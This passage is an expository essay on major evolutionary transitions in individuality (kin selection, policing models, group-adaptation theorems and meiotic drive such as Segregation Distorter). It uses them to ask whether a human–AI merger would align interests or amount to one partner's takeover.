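# When merging separate agents into one unit removes conflicts of interest

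## What it means for a merger to remove a conflict of interest

A major transition in individuality is an evolutionary event in which units that once reproduced independently become parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. The distant ancestors of human cells were single-celled organisms that lived and divided alone. A liver cell today leaves no descendants outside its body, and only the body has offspring. Such mergers have happened several times, and afterwards the parts usually compete with each other far less than free-living organisms do. Some biologists now ask whether people and AI systems could merge in a similar way. In both cases, the question is whether two agents that become one unit and stop fighting have merged their interests, or whether one of them has lost.

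### The major transitions

The idea took its present form in 1995, when the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry published the book *The Major Transitions in Evolution*. Szathmáry and Maynard Smith's shorter article, *The major evolutionary transitions* (1995), points out that no theory predicts that lineages should grow more complex over time, yet animals and plants are more complex than bacteria. The two biologists proposed that a small number of transitions account for the increase.

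Their list mixed two kinds of event. As Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023), in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, explain, biologists use "major transition" both for the appearance of a new kind of individual and for the appearance of a new system of inheritance, such as language. Only a new kind of individual requires a merger. The standard examples are these:

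- Genes that once copied themselves separately joined together in genomes.
- Two microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium, formed the eukaryotic cell, the complex type of cell found in animals, plants and fungi. The bacterium's descendants are the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy.
- Single cells formed multicellular bodies.
- Insects formed colonies in which most members do not breed, as in honeybees and termites. Biologists call such colonies eusocial.

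Mergers produce units nested inside one another, such as genes in cells, cells in bees, and bees in a hive. Each unit counts as an evolutionary individual to the extent that it varies, reproduces and passes on its traits, because natural selection can then act on it as a whole.

West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, set two conditions for a completed transition. The parts must be mutually dependent, meaning that they can reproduce only as part of the group, and conflict within the group must be negligible. Either condition can hold without the other. Social aphids have negligible conflict, but the breeding females can reproduce without their soldiers. In *Melipona*, a genus of stingless bees, queens and workers depend on each other, but young females still compete wastefully to become queens. Mutual dependence is therefore weak evidence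 that conflict is absent.

### Like partners and unlike partners

The biologist David Queller sorted the transitions into two types in 1997, and his lecture slides, *Liberté, egalité, fraternité*, compare them. Fraternal transitions join units of the same kind, usually relatives, such as the cells of a body or the insects of a colony. The early advantage is scale (a clump of cells is harder for a predator to eat), and later the members divide the work, including reproduction. Egalitarian transitions join units of different kinds, such as the archaeon and the bacterium. The advantage from the start is that each partner can do something the other cannot. Neither hands over its reproduction to the other, so a cell has to go on copying both its nucleus and its mitochondria.

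"Egalitarian" is an unfortunate word, since the partners need not have equal power. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, points out how unequal they became in the eukaryotic cell. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the whole cell. The bacterium became the mitochondrion, lost most of its genome and came under the control of the nucleus.

Biologists agree that kinship does the most to limit conflict in fraternal transitions, but they agree less about what limits it between unlike partners. Queller lists mutual dependence, while Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, names fairness in reproduction. Two partners that cannot live apart may still be in conflict over how to share what they produce together. Much less conflict remains if each can reproduce only in step with the other.

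### Relatedness and Hamilton's rule

Relatedness, written *r*, measures how much more likely than chance two parties are to carry the same gene variants. Clones have an *r* of 1, a parent and child 0.5, full siblings 0.5 on average, half-siblings 0.25, and strangers 0. A gene can spread by causing its carrier to have more offspring or to help relatives who are likely to carry copies of it. Inclusive fitness counts both effects, weighting the effects on relatives by *r*.

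Under Hamilton's rule, which W. D. Hamilton derived in 1964, natural selection favours costly help when *rB* − *C* > 0, where *r* is the helper's relatedness to the recipient, *B* is the benefit to the recipient and *C* is the cost to the helper. When an animal raises either siblings or its own offspring, both must be weighted by its relatedness to them. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (Bourke, 2023) gives the condition for raising siblings as *b* × *r*(siblings) > *c* × *r*(offspring), where *b* is the number of extra siblings raised and *c* is the number of offspring forgone.

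In an imaginary insect species, a mother mates with one male for life. Her daughter can leave the nest and raise four young, or stay and help her mother raise five more than the mother would manage alone. Staying is worth 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 to the daughter in inclusive fitness, and leaving is worth 4 × 0.5 = 2, so selection favours staying. If the extra young were half-siblings, staying would be worth only 1.25, and selection would favour leaving.

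For the mother, by contrast, her own offspring have a weight of 0.5, while her daughter's offspring, who are her grandchildren, have a weight of 0.25. The table below shows the calculation for both mother and daughter when the daughter could raise four young alone.

| Case | Daughter: stay / leave | Mother: daughter stays / leaves | Best outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual family, 5 extra siblings | 2.5 / 2 | 2.5 / 1 | Same: stay |
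| Sexual family, 3 extra siblings | 1.5 / 2 | 1.5 / 1 | Different |
| Clones, 3 extra siblings | 3 / 4 | 3 / 4 | Same: leave |

In the middle row, the mother's genes would spread best if the daughter stayed, but the daughter's would spread best if she left. This conflict cannot happen among clones, because every weight is 1, so whatever produces the most young is best for all of them.

A group can therefore satisfy Hamilton's rule and still contain conflict. If the daughter could add ten half-siblings, staying would be worth 2.5 and leaving 2, so selection would favour staying. But she would still gain twice as much from one offspring of her own as from one half-sibling, and so would every other helper in the nest. West and colleagues conclude that a larger benefit from cooperation cannot make up for low relatedness if the group is to act as a single individual.

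Relatedness also doesn't fully explain why particular groups form. Nowak and Allen (2015), in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant for the Evolution of Eusociality*, object that thousands of insect species have the same family relatedness but only a few have become eusocial. Queller, Rong and Liao (2015), in *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?*, reply that this is obvious from Hamilton's rule itself, because when *r* is held constant, the outcome depends on the other terms. The first two rows of the table show this.

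### Potential and actual conflict

The daughter and mother in the middle row have a potential conflict, meaning their best outcomes differ. The conflict becomes actual if the daughter tries to leave and the mother attacks her. The biologists Francis Ratnieks and Kern Reeve drew this distinction in 1992, and Bourke builds on it. Kinship determines whether a potential conflict exists, but whether it becomes actual also depends on much else, including who is stronger and who knows what.

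A colony can lack open conflict simply because its members don't have the information to act on their differing interests. If a honeybee queen mates with several males, her colony is a mixture of full sisters and half-sisters. A worker's genes would spread better if she raised her full sisters as queens in preference to her half-sisters. Workers cannot tell the two apart well enough to do this, so the favouritism never appears, but their interests differ just as much as if they could.

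Conflict also has to be judged separately for each decision, so a claim that a merger "removed the conflict" is incomplete unless the decision is specified. According to West and colleagues, biologists can treat a colony of the ant *Formica exsecta* as a single unit when they study foraging or waste disposal, but the queen and the workers are in clear conflict over how many males and females to raise.

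Ratnieks, Foster and Wenseleers (2006), in *Conflict Resolution in Insect Societies*, distinguish the outcome of a conflict, meaning whose interests prevail, from its resolution, meaning whatever reduces the harm to the colony. Bourke likewise measures resolution by the group's productivity. By this standard, a conflict can be well resolved even if one side gets nothing it would have gained by winning. This definition is sensible for studying how colonies thrive, but it leaves open which side lost.

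### Three ways for open conflict to end

Sometimes the parties' interests coincide. Two people tied together at the ankle for a three-legged race cannot beat each other, and if one trips, both fall. The cells of a young animal are in a similar position. They all descend from one fertilised egg, so a liver cell gains no evolutionary advantage by competing with the cells that will produce eggs or sperm. The body still has to divide its resources between survival and reproduction, but Bourke calls this a trade-off rather than a conflict because the same division is best for every cell.

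Shared fate can also remove conflicts of interest between unrelated parties, because no part can prosper unless the whole succeeds. In a species that reproduces without sex, all the genes in a genome pass to the next generation together. *The resolution of evolutionary conflicts within species* (Ågren, Arnqvist and Rowe, 2024) describes conflict in such genomes as virtually absent. A microbe's fate can be tied just as closely to its host's if the microbes in each host are clones and pass only from host parent to offspring. Such a microbe can spread only by helping its host reproduce.

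Competition can also stop because something suppresses it, even though the interests still differ. When one child cuts a cake and the other chooses the first piece, both want the larger piece, but the cutter can do no better than to cut evenly. Honeybee workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males, but other workers destroy these eggs. Biologists call this policing. West and colleagues report that policing works so well in honeybees that selection now favours workers that hardly try to reproduce. In *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Frank (2003) argues more generally that individuals that cannot compete with their neighbours can increase their own success only by making the group more productive.

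For judging a merger, it seems better to treat policing as suppressing the workers' conflict of interest than as removing it. West and colleagues hold that complete repression of competition does unite a group's interests, and formal models of policing support a version of that claim. But Ågren and colleagues observe that conflict resolution often deals only with the manifestation of a conflict and leaves its source in place. Working is a policed worker's best option, but her genes would still spread faster if she alone could raise sons. If the policing failed, workers would again gain by competing.

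The remaining possibility is a takeover, in which the partners' interests still differ but one partner loses the means to pursue its own. For example, two brothers who quarrel over the family car stop quarrelling when one loses his driving licence, but he still wants the car as much as before.

Insect colonies provide a close biological parallel. A female larva that develops into a queen will have offspring of her own, with an *r* of 0.5. If she becomes a worker and another larva becomes a queen instead, that queen's offspring will be her nieces and nephews, with an *r* of 0.25 (0.375 in ants, bees and wasps, which inherit genes in an unusual way). Each larva therefore has an evolutionary interest in becoming a queen. The adults are equally related to all the larvae, so they have no such interest in any particular one, and in many species they probably control how a larva develops. Bourke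 notes that the potential conflict may then never become actual. Bourke and Ratnieks (1999), in *Kin conflict over caste determination in social Hymenoptera*, conclude that larvae develop "for the good of the colony" only if there was no potential conflict to begin with or if they have lost control of their own fate. The nest would look equally peaceful in both cases.

It helps to tell these endings apart if we imagine giving the parties back the options they have lost. Cells with identical genes would have no new reason to compete. But workers that were no longer policed would lay eggs, and larvae that controlled their own development would more often become queens.

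A merger that begins with coercion can end in agreement. *Eusociality through conflict dissolution* models a mother who manipulates her offspring into helping against their evolutionary interest. Once she has their help, selection favours mothers who specialise in laying eggs, and the benefit of each helper's work rises. In terms of the table, the family moves from three extra siblings to five, at which point staying is best for the daughter too and coercion is no longer needed. The model shows only that this can happen under the right conditions, and it gives no reason to assume that any particular takeover will go that way.

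### Evolutionary interest, welfare and preference

Here, a party's "interest" means its evolutionary interest, the outcome that would best spread its genes. This can differ from what the party wants and from what is good for it. A couple who use contraception because they would rather not have children act against their evolutionary interest, and their lives may well be better for it.

In the first row of the table, the daughter spreads more copies of her genes by staying to help. If her descendants evolve into workers without ovaries, they may have no evolutionary conflict with the colony over whether to stay, but they have still lost their autonomy, in the sense that they can no longer leave and breed. We can't tell from the arithmetic whether a worker's life goes well, or whether workers have any subjective experience.

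Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, imagines human groups that have evolved a single breeding line, like a queen bee's, with everyone else sterile. He considers this almost infinitely unlikely. But the members of such a group would be close kin with minimal conflicts between them, and natural selection would integrate them ever more closely into the group. The merger would be very successful by the evolutionary measure, yet Rainey calls it "truly horrific" from the standpoint of people alive now.

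Loss of autonomy is a poor test for a takeover, because Rainey (2026) finds that the parts lost autonomy in every known transition, including the origin of multicellular bodies, where the cells' interests coincided. Autonomy may still be what people would most mind losing.

### Why the unlike partners are the closer precedent

An AI system has no genes to share with its user, so *r* is zero in any useful sense, and relatedness, the main mechanism that aligns interests in bodies and insect colonies, is unavailable. Rainey accordingly treats the formation of a possible human–AI individual as an egalitarian transition, comparable to the origin of the eukaryotic cell. He later complicated the comparison by adding that AI comes out of the human lineage and did not begin as an independent organism, but he thinks this would not protect humans if selection came to act on the pair.

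The word "interest" needs adjusting for an AI partner. An AI system has evolutionary interests only if its copies vary, reproduce and pass on their differences, and Rainey notes that AI devices do not reproduce in this way unless people arrange it. Even without evolutionary interests, an AI system may have goals, or its owners may have goals for it, and those goals can conflict with a user's welfare.

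Biologists understand the egalitarian cases less well than the fraternal ones, which are more numerous and mostly more recent, and so easier to study. In 2015, West and colleagues wrote that there was still no formal theory of the conditions that would eliminate conflict between partners of different species.

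## Models of when a group acts as a single agent

The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank has modelled how unrelated partners might stop competing, though biologists may lack a complete theory of how unlike partners do so. *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups* (Frank, 1995) starts from the earliest replicating molecules, which had to form cooperative groups before they could copy their genetic material accurately. Parasites that took the benefits of a group without contributing should have ruined it. Kinship can't fully explain why they didn't, because the molecules were of different kinds. Frank proposed that members of a group spend some of their own resources on suppressing competition within the group.

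### Frank's policing model

Each member of the group has two inherited traits. One is how hard it competes with its neighbours for local resources, written *z*. The other is how much it spends on policing, written *a*. A bar over a letter marks the group's average. In the version that Frank published in 2003, a member's fitness is

*w* = (1 − *ca* − *dz*) × [*ā* + (1 − *ā*)*z*/*z̄*] × [1 − (1 − *ā*)*z̄*]

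The first factor is the member's vigour after policing and competing have reduced it, where *c* is the reduction per unit of policing and *d* the reduction per unit of competing. The middle factor is the member's share of the group's resources. Policing protects a fraction *ā* of them, which the members split equally. They compete for the rest, and a member that competes twice as hard as the average gets twice the average share of it. The last factor is the group's total success. Competition that policing does not prevent reduces it, much as overgrazing reduces what a shared pasture can yield.

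Suppose that nobody polices and that competing does not directly reduce a member's own fitness. A member gains by competing harder than its neighbours. But if it carries genes for hard competition, its relatives in the group probably carry them too, and the whole group produces less. The two effects balance when competitiveness reaches 1 − *r*, where *r* is the relatedness between group members. Every member then has a fitness of *r*.

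In this model, *r* measures a member's relatedness to its whole group, including itself, so even a member of a group of strangers has some stake in the group. With four strangers, each makes up a quarter of the group, so *r* is 0.25, and with *n* strangers it is 1/*n*. For a pair of full siblings, *r* is 0.75, the average of 1 for oneself and 0.5 for the sibling. Frank (1996) explains this at some length in *Policing and group cohesion when resources vary* because people often assume that *r* must be zero among strangers.

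Suppose each unit of policing reduces an individual's vigour by *c* = 0.5. Without policing, fitness is 0.25 for the four strangers and 0.75 for the two siblings. A mutant that puts 0.1 into policing loses 5% of its vigour and raises its group's success by about 0.019 in either group. That is a gain of 7.5% for the strangers but only 2.5% for the siblings, so the gain exceeds the mutant's loss only among the strangers. In general, a little policing can spread when *r* is less than 1 − *c*.

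Solving the equation for *c* = 0.5 and *d* = 0 gives these long-run values:

| | Four strangers (*r* = 0.25) | Two siblings (*r* = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness before policing | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Fitness before policing | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Policing in the long run | 0.67 | 0 |
| Competitiveness in the long run | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Fitness in the long run | 0.33 | 0.75 |

Policing helps the strangers, but their fitness stays far below that of siblings without policing. When complete policing lowers fitness by only 0.1, both groups police completely, and fitness rises to 0.9 in each.

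In Frank's model, low relatedness favours policing. This surprising result depends heavily on how badly unrelated individuals do without it. A hundred unrelated individuals without policing would have a fitness of 0.01, so almost any improvement would justify the resources spent on policing. Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019) note in *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation* that critics have faulted the model for assumptions that make policing especially likely to evolve.

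Policing in this model has an immediate benefit because it stops damage to the group. Frank also modelled ostracism, which brings a benefit only later. Members act cooperatively or selfishly in one period, the cooperators can drive out selfish members at some cost to themselves, and the remaining members continue into a second period. Ostracism can spread in a population that lacks it if its cost is below *K*(*d* − *r*)/(1 − *d*), where *K* is the weight of the second period and *d* is now the cost of cooperating. With *K* = 1 and *d* = 0.6, ostracism would evolve in groups of four strangers at any cost up to 0.875, in pairs of strangers only up to 0.25, and in pairs of siblings not at all. Low relatedness therefore favours enforcement again, although here the group becomes more cooperative by losing selfish members.

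### Why the conflict can come back

In the table, the strangers' competitiveness doubles from 0.75 to 1.5 after policing evolves. Policing cancels two-thirds of their competitive effort, and since the effort itself carries no penalty, selection favours members that put in more of it. The competition that gets through falls from 0.75 to 0.5, so the group looks more peaceful. But if policing suddenly stopped, all 1.5 units would get through, and the group's success would fall below zero (1 − 1.5). Frank compares this to a deep-sea fish, whose high internal pressure is harmless at depth but makes it explode at the surface.

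When policing takes few resources, the strangers and the siblings both have a fitness of 0.9, so measuring productivity alone would not distinguish them. But the strangers' competitiveness rises towards 3, while the siblings' rises only to about 1/3. Without policing, the siblings would still achieve about two-thirds of the maximum fitness, while the strangers' group would collapse.

This build-up depends on the assumption that competing doesn't reduce a member's fitness. If it does, members of a well-policed group lose fitness for almost no gain, and selection favours those that compete less. When policing and competing each carry a fitness penalty of 0.1 per unit, the four strangers settle at a competitiveness of about 0.45, compared with 0.73 without policing. Honeybee workers, which hardly try to reproduce, look more like this case. So to predict whether a suppressed conflict will fade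 or build up, we need to know how much a futile attempt harms the party that makes it.

### Policing by the strong

Members of real groups differ in strength. Frank added this to the model by replacing the 1 at the start of the equation with each member's own level of resources. In one example, each unit of policing uses 0.1 units of resources, half the members have 7.5% more resources than average, and the other half have 7.5% less. The stronger half do all the policing and use their entire surplus on it, so all members end up with the same fitness.

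This picture of control by the strong is rather benign because of how the equation divides resources. Policing protects a fraction of them, and every member gets an equal share of that fraction, whoever did the policing. Flack, de Waal and Krakauer (2005), who study conflict in animal societies, likewise define policing as impartial. But Frank expects the strong to police partly because they have more to gain if they control most of the group's reproduction. The equation has no term for that gain, so we can't use it to predict how often policing by the strong would turn into a takeover.

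Frank uses the word "domestication" for cases where one partner dominates the others, as a host may dominate the symbiotic microbes that live inside it. The symbionts compete with each other to reach the host's offspring, which can harm the host. One remedy is for the host to block the harmful behaviour directly, for example by keeping symbionts away from the sites where they pass to the next generation. This benefits the host immediately.

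Alternatively, the host can pass on a random sample of its symbionts. A symbiont then gains nothing by outcompeting its neighbours, and over many generations the symbionts should evolve to compete less and perhaps to help the host more. But Frank credits Hoekstra with pointing out that a host with this kind of control gets no better symbionts in its own lifetime. The control therefore spreads only under further conditions. Related hosts might share symbionts for long enough to benefit together in competition with other groups of hosts, or the control might have a useful side effect, such as keeping out parasites.

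Frank describes domestication as the dominant partner aligning the subordinates' reproductive interests with its own. As with policed workers, the alignment lasts only as long as the control does, and the symbionts had no comparable control over the host.

### Gardner and Grafen's theorem

Frank's models show how competition can fall, but not how far it must fall before we can treat the group as one agent. Biologists routinely predict an animal's behaviour by treating it as if it were trying to maximise something, and this works well. Gardner and Grafen, in *Capturing the superorganism* (2009), worked out when this is also valid for a group.

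They began with an equation by George Price that splits natural selection into two parts:

expected change in *p* = cov(*w*, *p*) between groups + average cov(*w*, *p*) within groups

Here *p* is the frequency of a gene, *w* is relative fitness, and "cov" (covariance) measures how much the two rise and fall together. A gene can spread because groups with more of it do better than other groups, or because its carriers do better than other members of their own group. If the within-group term is zero, the gene's frequency changes only through differences in success between groups.

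Gardner and Grafen then listed six logical links that should hold if selection really does push groups towards their best possible design. If every group is already doing as well as it can, for instance, no gene should change in frequency and no new mutant should spread. If all groups fall equally short, at least one possible mutant should be able to spread. They checked the links in three situations:

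- In groups of clones, all six hold. The members have no genetic differences for selection to act on.
- In groups with complete repression of competition, four hold. The members may differ genetically, but all have the same expected fitness.
- In all other groups, none of the six is guaranteed.

Two of the links fail under repression because a better group might need a particular mixture of genotypes, and a rare mutant won't necessarily be in a group with that mixture.

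The theorem implies that selection between groups, even when strong, isn't enough to make a group an adapted unit, contrary to a common view. In Frank's model, four unpoliced strangers settle at a competitiveness of 0.75. Without selection between groups it would rise to 1, but the best level for the group is zero. The outcome is a compromise between selection within groups and selection between them, so it can't be predicted from what is best for the group. Selection between groups doesn't require social life, since groups that happen to contain more animals with good eyesight will do better.

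Gardner and Grafen concede that no real species has exactly zero selection within groups. They regard the theorem as a usable approximation where such selection is negligible, and suggest that honeybee colonies may meet this condition for most traits. They also argue that policing cannot be an adaptation of the group, because the group becomes an agent only once something has suppressed competition within it. Policing must therefore have originated because it served the interests of the individuals that do it.

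A group can come close to qualifying as a single agent even if its members lack the shared interests of clones. Gardner and Grafen write that members under complete repression "may differ in their ultimate objectives", but the limits on what they can do bring them into agreement about how to act.

### Objections and an extension to castes

Okasha and Paternotte (2012), in *Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis*, accept the general method but question why clones should rank above policed groups. Gardner and Grafen considered only the gene variants present in the population. Clones in one group have no genetic differences, so on this definition selection can't act within the group. But clones can still differ in fitness, for example because some get more help than others, and selection could act on those differences if we also consider variants that might arise. On this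 broader definition, which Grafen had used in earlier work on individuals, what matters is equal fitness within each group, which repression guarantees but clonality doesn't.

Okasha and Paternotte do not say which definition is better, but the narrower one favours clones. Suppose groups with equal numbers of genotypes A and B do better than groups of all A or all B. Even with complete repression, the population can reach a balance in which neither genotype spreads, although some groups are better than others. Clonal groups can't get stuck this way as long as a group's fitness depends only on its genes.

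Okasha and Paternotte also distinguish members that share a common fate from members that have identical fates. Genetically identical aphids that live in a cluster but don't interact may all do equally well, but only because they are equally good at looking after themselves. Okasha and Paternotte's test is to imagine changing the genes of a few members. If the altered members then do better or worse than their neighbours, nothing about the group was keeping their fitness equal.

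Imagining that a selfish mutant appears in a group gives a different result from imagining that the group's policing has failed. A policed group can absorb the mutant, because the policing suppresses it too, but the group is vulnerable if the policing fails. A group of clones does not rely on policing, but it may have no defence against a selfish mutant. For any merger, it therefore seems worth asking whether a failure of policing or the appearance of a selfish mutant is more likely.

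Another limitation of Gardner and Grafen's model was that it treated all members as interchangeable, but insect colonies, the original "superorganisms", have queens and workers. *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2026) extended the theory to a colony with one queen and workers that never reproduce. It covers three versions, in which the colony's characteristics depend on the queen's genes, the workers' genes or both. All six links hold in every version, because only the queen has offspring, so there is no selection within the colony.

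If the workers' genes have any influence, the queen must also be related to the workers, though the relatedness can be very low. A gene that makes workers build a better nest can spread only if the queen carries copies of it and passes them on. Without any relatedness, better nests might be possible, but selection could not improve the workers' part in building them.

The version with full queen control requires no relatedness. The workers then count as an extension of the queen's own body, and the mathematics is the same as for a single animal. Twyman and Gardner include this version to explore the logic and do not consider it realistic, but it shows that a colony can fully meet the theorem's criterion for a single agent even when most of its members have no influence on what it does. A complete takeover satisfies that criterion as well as a complete alignment of interests does.

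The extension also requires a single queen to monopolize reproduction completely. Biologists have found this only in some stingless bees and some ants. In many other species, workers can lay male eggs or the colony has several queens. Selection can then operate within the colony, and when it does, all six links fail. The model also does not explain how colonies with sterile workers first arose, because it assumes that such a colony already exists.

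### Is there enforcement at every level of life?

Only relatives can be clonal, so a group of unrelated individuals can act as a unit only if something restrains its members. Ågren and colleagues argue in their 2019 review that such restraint occurs throughout nature. They found mechanisms that suppress selfish behaviour in genomes, complex cells, multicellular bodies, animal societies and partnerships between species. They call these mechanisms enforcement, which they define as an action that evolves at least partly because it reduces selfishness within a cooperative alliance.

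Their formal definition of enforcement starts from the selfishness that one member experiences, *y* = Σ *βᵢzᵢ*, where *zᵢ* is how selfish partner *i* is and *βᵢ* is how strongly the member interacts with it. Enforcement is anything the member does that lowers *y*. The member can change its partners' behaviour, as when male superb fairy-wrens punish helpers that experimenters have prevented from helping. It can also choose its partners. Large fish visit stations where smaller cleaner fish eat their parasites, and a visitor that gets bitten is less likely to return to that station. Suppose a fish divides its visits equally between two cleaners with selfishness of 0.8 and 0.2, so that *y* is 0.5. If it shifts 90% of its visits to the less selfish cleaner, *y* falls to 0.26, although neither cleaner's behaviour has changed.

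The review also includes six mathematical models, each based on a different kind of alliance, from early replicating molecules to plants and their pollinators. Enforcement evolves in all six over a wide range of conditions, although high costs can prevent it or make it less effective. The model of early replicators is especially relevant to shared fate. Being in the same cell gives replicators a common interest that is too weak to produce much cooperation directly but strong enough to make enforcement worthwhile. Enforcement then allows a high level of cooperation to evolve.

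These results support the claim that enforcement is widespread, but not that it is always the main cause of cooperation, which Ågren and colleagues don't claim. They acknowledge that their survey can include only examples where somebody has looked for enforcement. This may make enforcement seem more common than it is, but the survey may also undercount it, because enforcement that works very well is hard to see. If no helper ever shirks, no observer will see one punished, so the fairy-wren experiment had to create the shirking.

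In *Broad definitions of enforcement are unhelpful for understanding evolutionary mechanisms of cooperation*, Engelhardt and Taborsky (2020) objected to defining "enforcement" broadly. According to the published response, they agreed that enforcement is central to cooperation but thought the word should keep something like its everyday meaning, in which one party uses force to benefit itself at another's expense. They also wanted to distinguish clearly between making a partner cooperate by harming it and doing so by helping it.

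Ågren, Davies and Foster replied to this criticism and rejected both points. They said that their definition followed established usage and had a precise mathematical form, whereas the everyday definition would also cover predators and parasites. On harming and helping, they argued that a host can increase the proportion of useful microbes in its gut by poisoning the harmful ones or by feeding the useful ones, and that the evolutionary effect on cooperation can be exactly the same.

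The reply is convincing if the aim is to explain how cooperation evolves, but Engelhardt and Taborsky's distinction still matters for judging a merger. A partner that cooperates because it is well fed would lose something by leaving, whereas one that cooperates to avoid being poisoned might do better elsewhere if it could leave.

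## Genes sharing a genome

The earliest major transition joined separate genes into genomes. Most genes now sit on chromosomes, long strands of DNA that a cell copies in full before it divides. Without sex, all the genes in a genome are passed on together, so a gene that makes its cell grow poorly also leaves fewer copies of itself.

This shared fate weakens once genes can move between lineages. In their 2019 review, Ågren and colleagues point out that even a little gene transfer between bacteria can favour selfish genetic elements, stretches of DNA that spread by raising their own transmission, even when this harms the organism that carries them. Sex has a much larger effect because it places every gene among a new set of genes each generation. A harmful gene can then move into healthy lineages before the damage it does eliminates it.

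### The lottery of meiosis

Animals such as mice and flies have their chromosomes in pairs, one from each parent. Meiosis, the cell division that produces sperm and eggs, puts one chromosome from each pair into each sperm or egg. In fair meiosis, each member of a pair has a 50% chance of being the one included. *What can we learn from selfish loci that break Mendel's law?* (Zanders, 2022) describes this as the pattern that Gregor Mendel worked out before anyone knew that chromosomes carry genes.

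Suppose a mouse carries two versions of a gene, A and B, and has ten pups. On average, five pups inherit A and five inherit B. If A makes the mouse healthier and she has twelve pups instead, an average of six inherit A, but six also inherit B, and the same is true of every other gene copy she carries. As long as each pup is equally likely to inherit A or B, A can reach more pups only by increasing the total number of pups.

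If A could get into 90% of the pups, but doing so reduced the litter to eight, A would end up in 7.2 pups on average, B in 0.8, and each gene copy on the other chromosomes in four. A would spread, although the mouse and nearly all her other genes would do worse.

In people, the two copies of a gene seem to have almost equal chances of being passed on. Carioscia, Weaver and colleagues (2022), in *A method for low-coverage single-gamete sequence analysis*, analysed DNA from 41,189 sperm from 25 men and found that transmission was close to 50:50. This kind of test can't detect genes that leave sperm carrying the other copy alive but unable to swim properly, as happens in some mice. Still, according to *Signatures of sex ratio distortion in humans*, nobody has definitively identified a human gene that biases transmission in its own favour.

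Even a perfect 50:50 ratio would not prove that there is no conflict. Veller (2022), in *Mendel's First Law*, recalls the biologist Graham Bell's suggestion that genomes might be full of genes that strongly bias inheritance but are so evenly matched that their effects cancel out.

### How Segregation Distorter works

A meiotic driver is a selfish genetic element that gets into more than its fair half of the sperm or eggs. One of the best-studied is Segregation Distorter (SD), a group of linked genes on chromosome 2 of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. In a male with one SD chromosome and one normal one, it works roughly like this:

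1. The SD chromosome carries a shortened extra copy of a gene called *RanGAP*, which helps control what enters the cell nucleus.
2. The protein from this copy ends up in the wrong place, inside the nucleus, and disrupts the import of other proteins.
3. Developing sperm normally repack their DNA with special proteins called protamines. Gingell and McLean (2020), in *A Protamine Knockdown Mimics the Function of Sd in Drosophila melanogaster*, explain that this repacking fails when import is disrupted.
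4. The sperm that die are those whose own chromosome 2 has a long run of a repeated sequence called *Responder*. SD chromosomes lack this long run, so the sperm that carry them survive.

Biologists still don't fully understand why *Responder* makes sperm vulnerable. *Disruption of small RNAs and mechanistic variation in Segregation Distorter* (Edvalson, Wei and colleagues, 2026) links the killing of sperm to RNA made from the *Responder* sequence.

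If chromosomes exchanged segments in the wrong place, the killer gene could end up next to a long *Responder* sequence and destroy the sperm that carried it. SD chromosomes often have reversed segments that prevent such exchanges, but without exchange, harmful mutations build up on the SD chromosome.

SD chromosomes seriously harm the flies that carry them. *Large-Scale Selective Sweep among Segregation Distorter Chromosomes in African Populations* reports that carrier males are less fertile, as expected when half their sperm die, and that males with two SD chromosomes are often sterile. Many SD chromosomes also carry mutations that kill any fly inheriting them from both parents. SD's frequency in most populations is only 1–5%.

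Along with these costs, suppressors elsewhere in the genome may also help keep SD rare. Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025), in *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, tested 90 strains of flies from North Carolina. They bred males that carried an SD chromosome and genes from one of the strains, then counted how many of the offspring inherited SD. Without suppressors, all of them did. Only two strains had a *Responder* sequence that seemed too short for SD to target. In 74 of the other 88, fewer than 90% of the offspring inherited SD, which Chang and colleagues took as a sign of suppressors. Their abstract gives a lower count of 52 strains out of 90, which is still more than half.

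They also traced one strong suppressor to a small region of the X chromosome. SD males with this suppressor averaged 225 offspring, compared with 104 for those without it. A gene that blocks SD can therefore benefit immediately, whereas a host that controls competition among its microbes may not.

It is less certain that all these suppressors evolved in response to SD. Chang and colleagues note that suppressors are also common in a Texas population without SD, so some may have already existed for other reasons.

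### The parliament of genes

In the 1970s, the biologist Egbert Leigh proposed a general reason why drivers don't wreck genomes. In a passage that Frank quotes, he compared the genome to a parliament that stops "cabals of a few" from profiting at the expense of the "commonwealth".

In a male with SD, sperm with and without SD are equally likely to carry a given gene on chromosome 3, so killing the sperm without SD doesn't help that gene spread. The gene spreads less when the male has fewer offspring, and when more of those offspring inherit SD's harmful mutations. Selection therefore favours a mutation on chromosome 3 that suppresses SD. The same is true of most of the genome, so a suppressor could arise in many places.

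Veller tested whether suppression comes from the majority of genes, which are not linked to the driver. Genes near the driver can also evolve to suppress it, and selection on them is often stronger than on unlinked genes. A suppressor that arises beside the non-driving version of the gene tends to be inherited with it, and so avoids the harm the driver causes.

In one of Veller's examples, a driver gets into 52.5% of a carrier's sperm or eggs, and individuals with two copies of it lose 10% of their fitness. By his formulas, a new suppressor right next to the driver's position has about a 2.5% chance of becoming established, while one on another chromosome has a 0.25% chance. Suppression can still be more likely to come from other chromosomes, because together they carry more genes. If chromosomes were all the same length and never exchanged segments, this would be the case in a genome with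 more than 11 pairs. For a driver that gets into 75% of sperm or eggs, more than two pairs would be enough.

Leigh's argument applies best to strong drivers. When drive is weak or suppression lowers fitness, genes close to the driver may do most of the suppressing.

### Scott and West's model

In *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, Scott and West (2019) asked how far selfish genes can push an organism's traits away from what is best for the organism. They modelled "trait distorters", genes that increase their own transmission by changing a trait.

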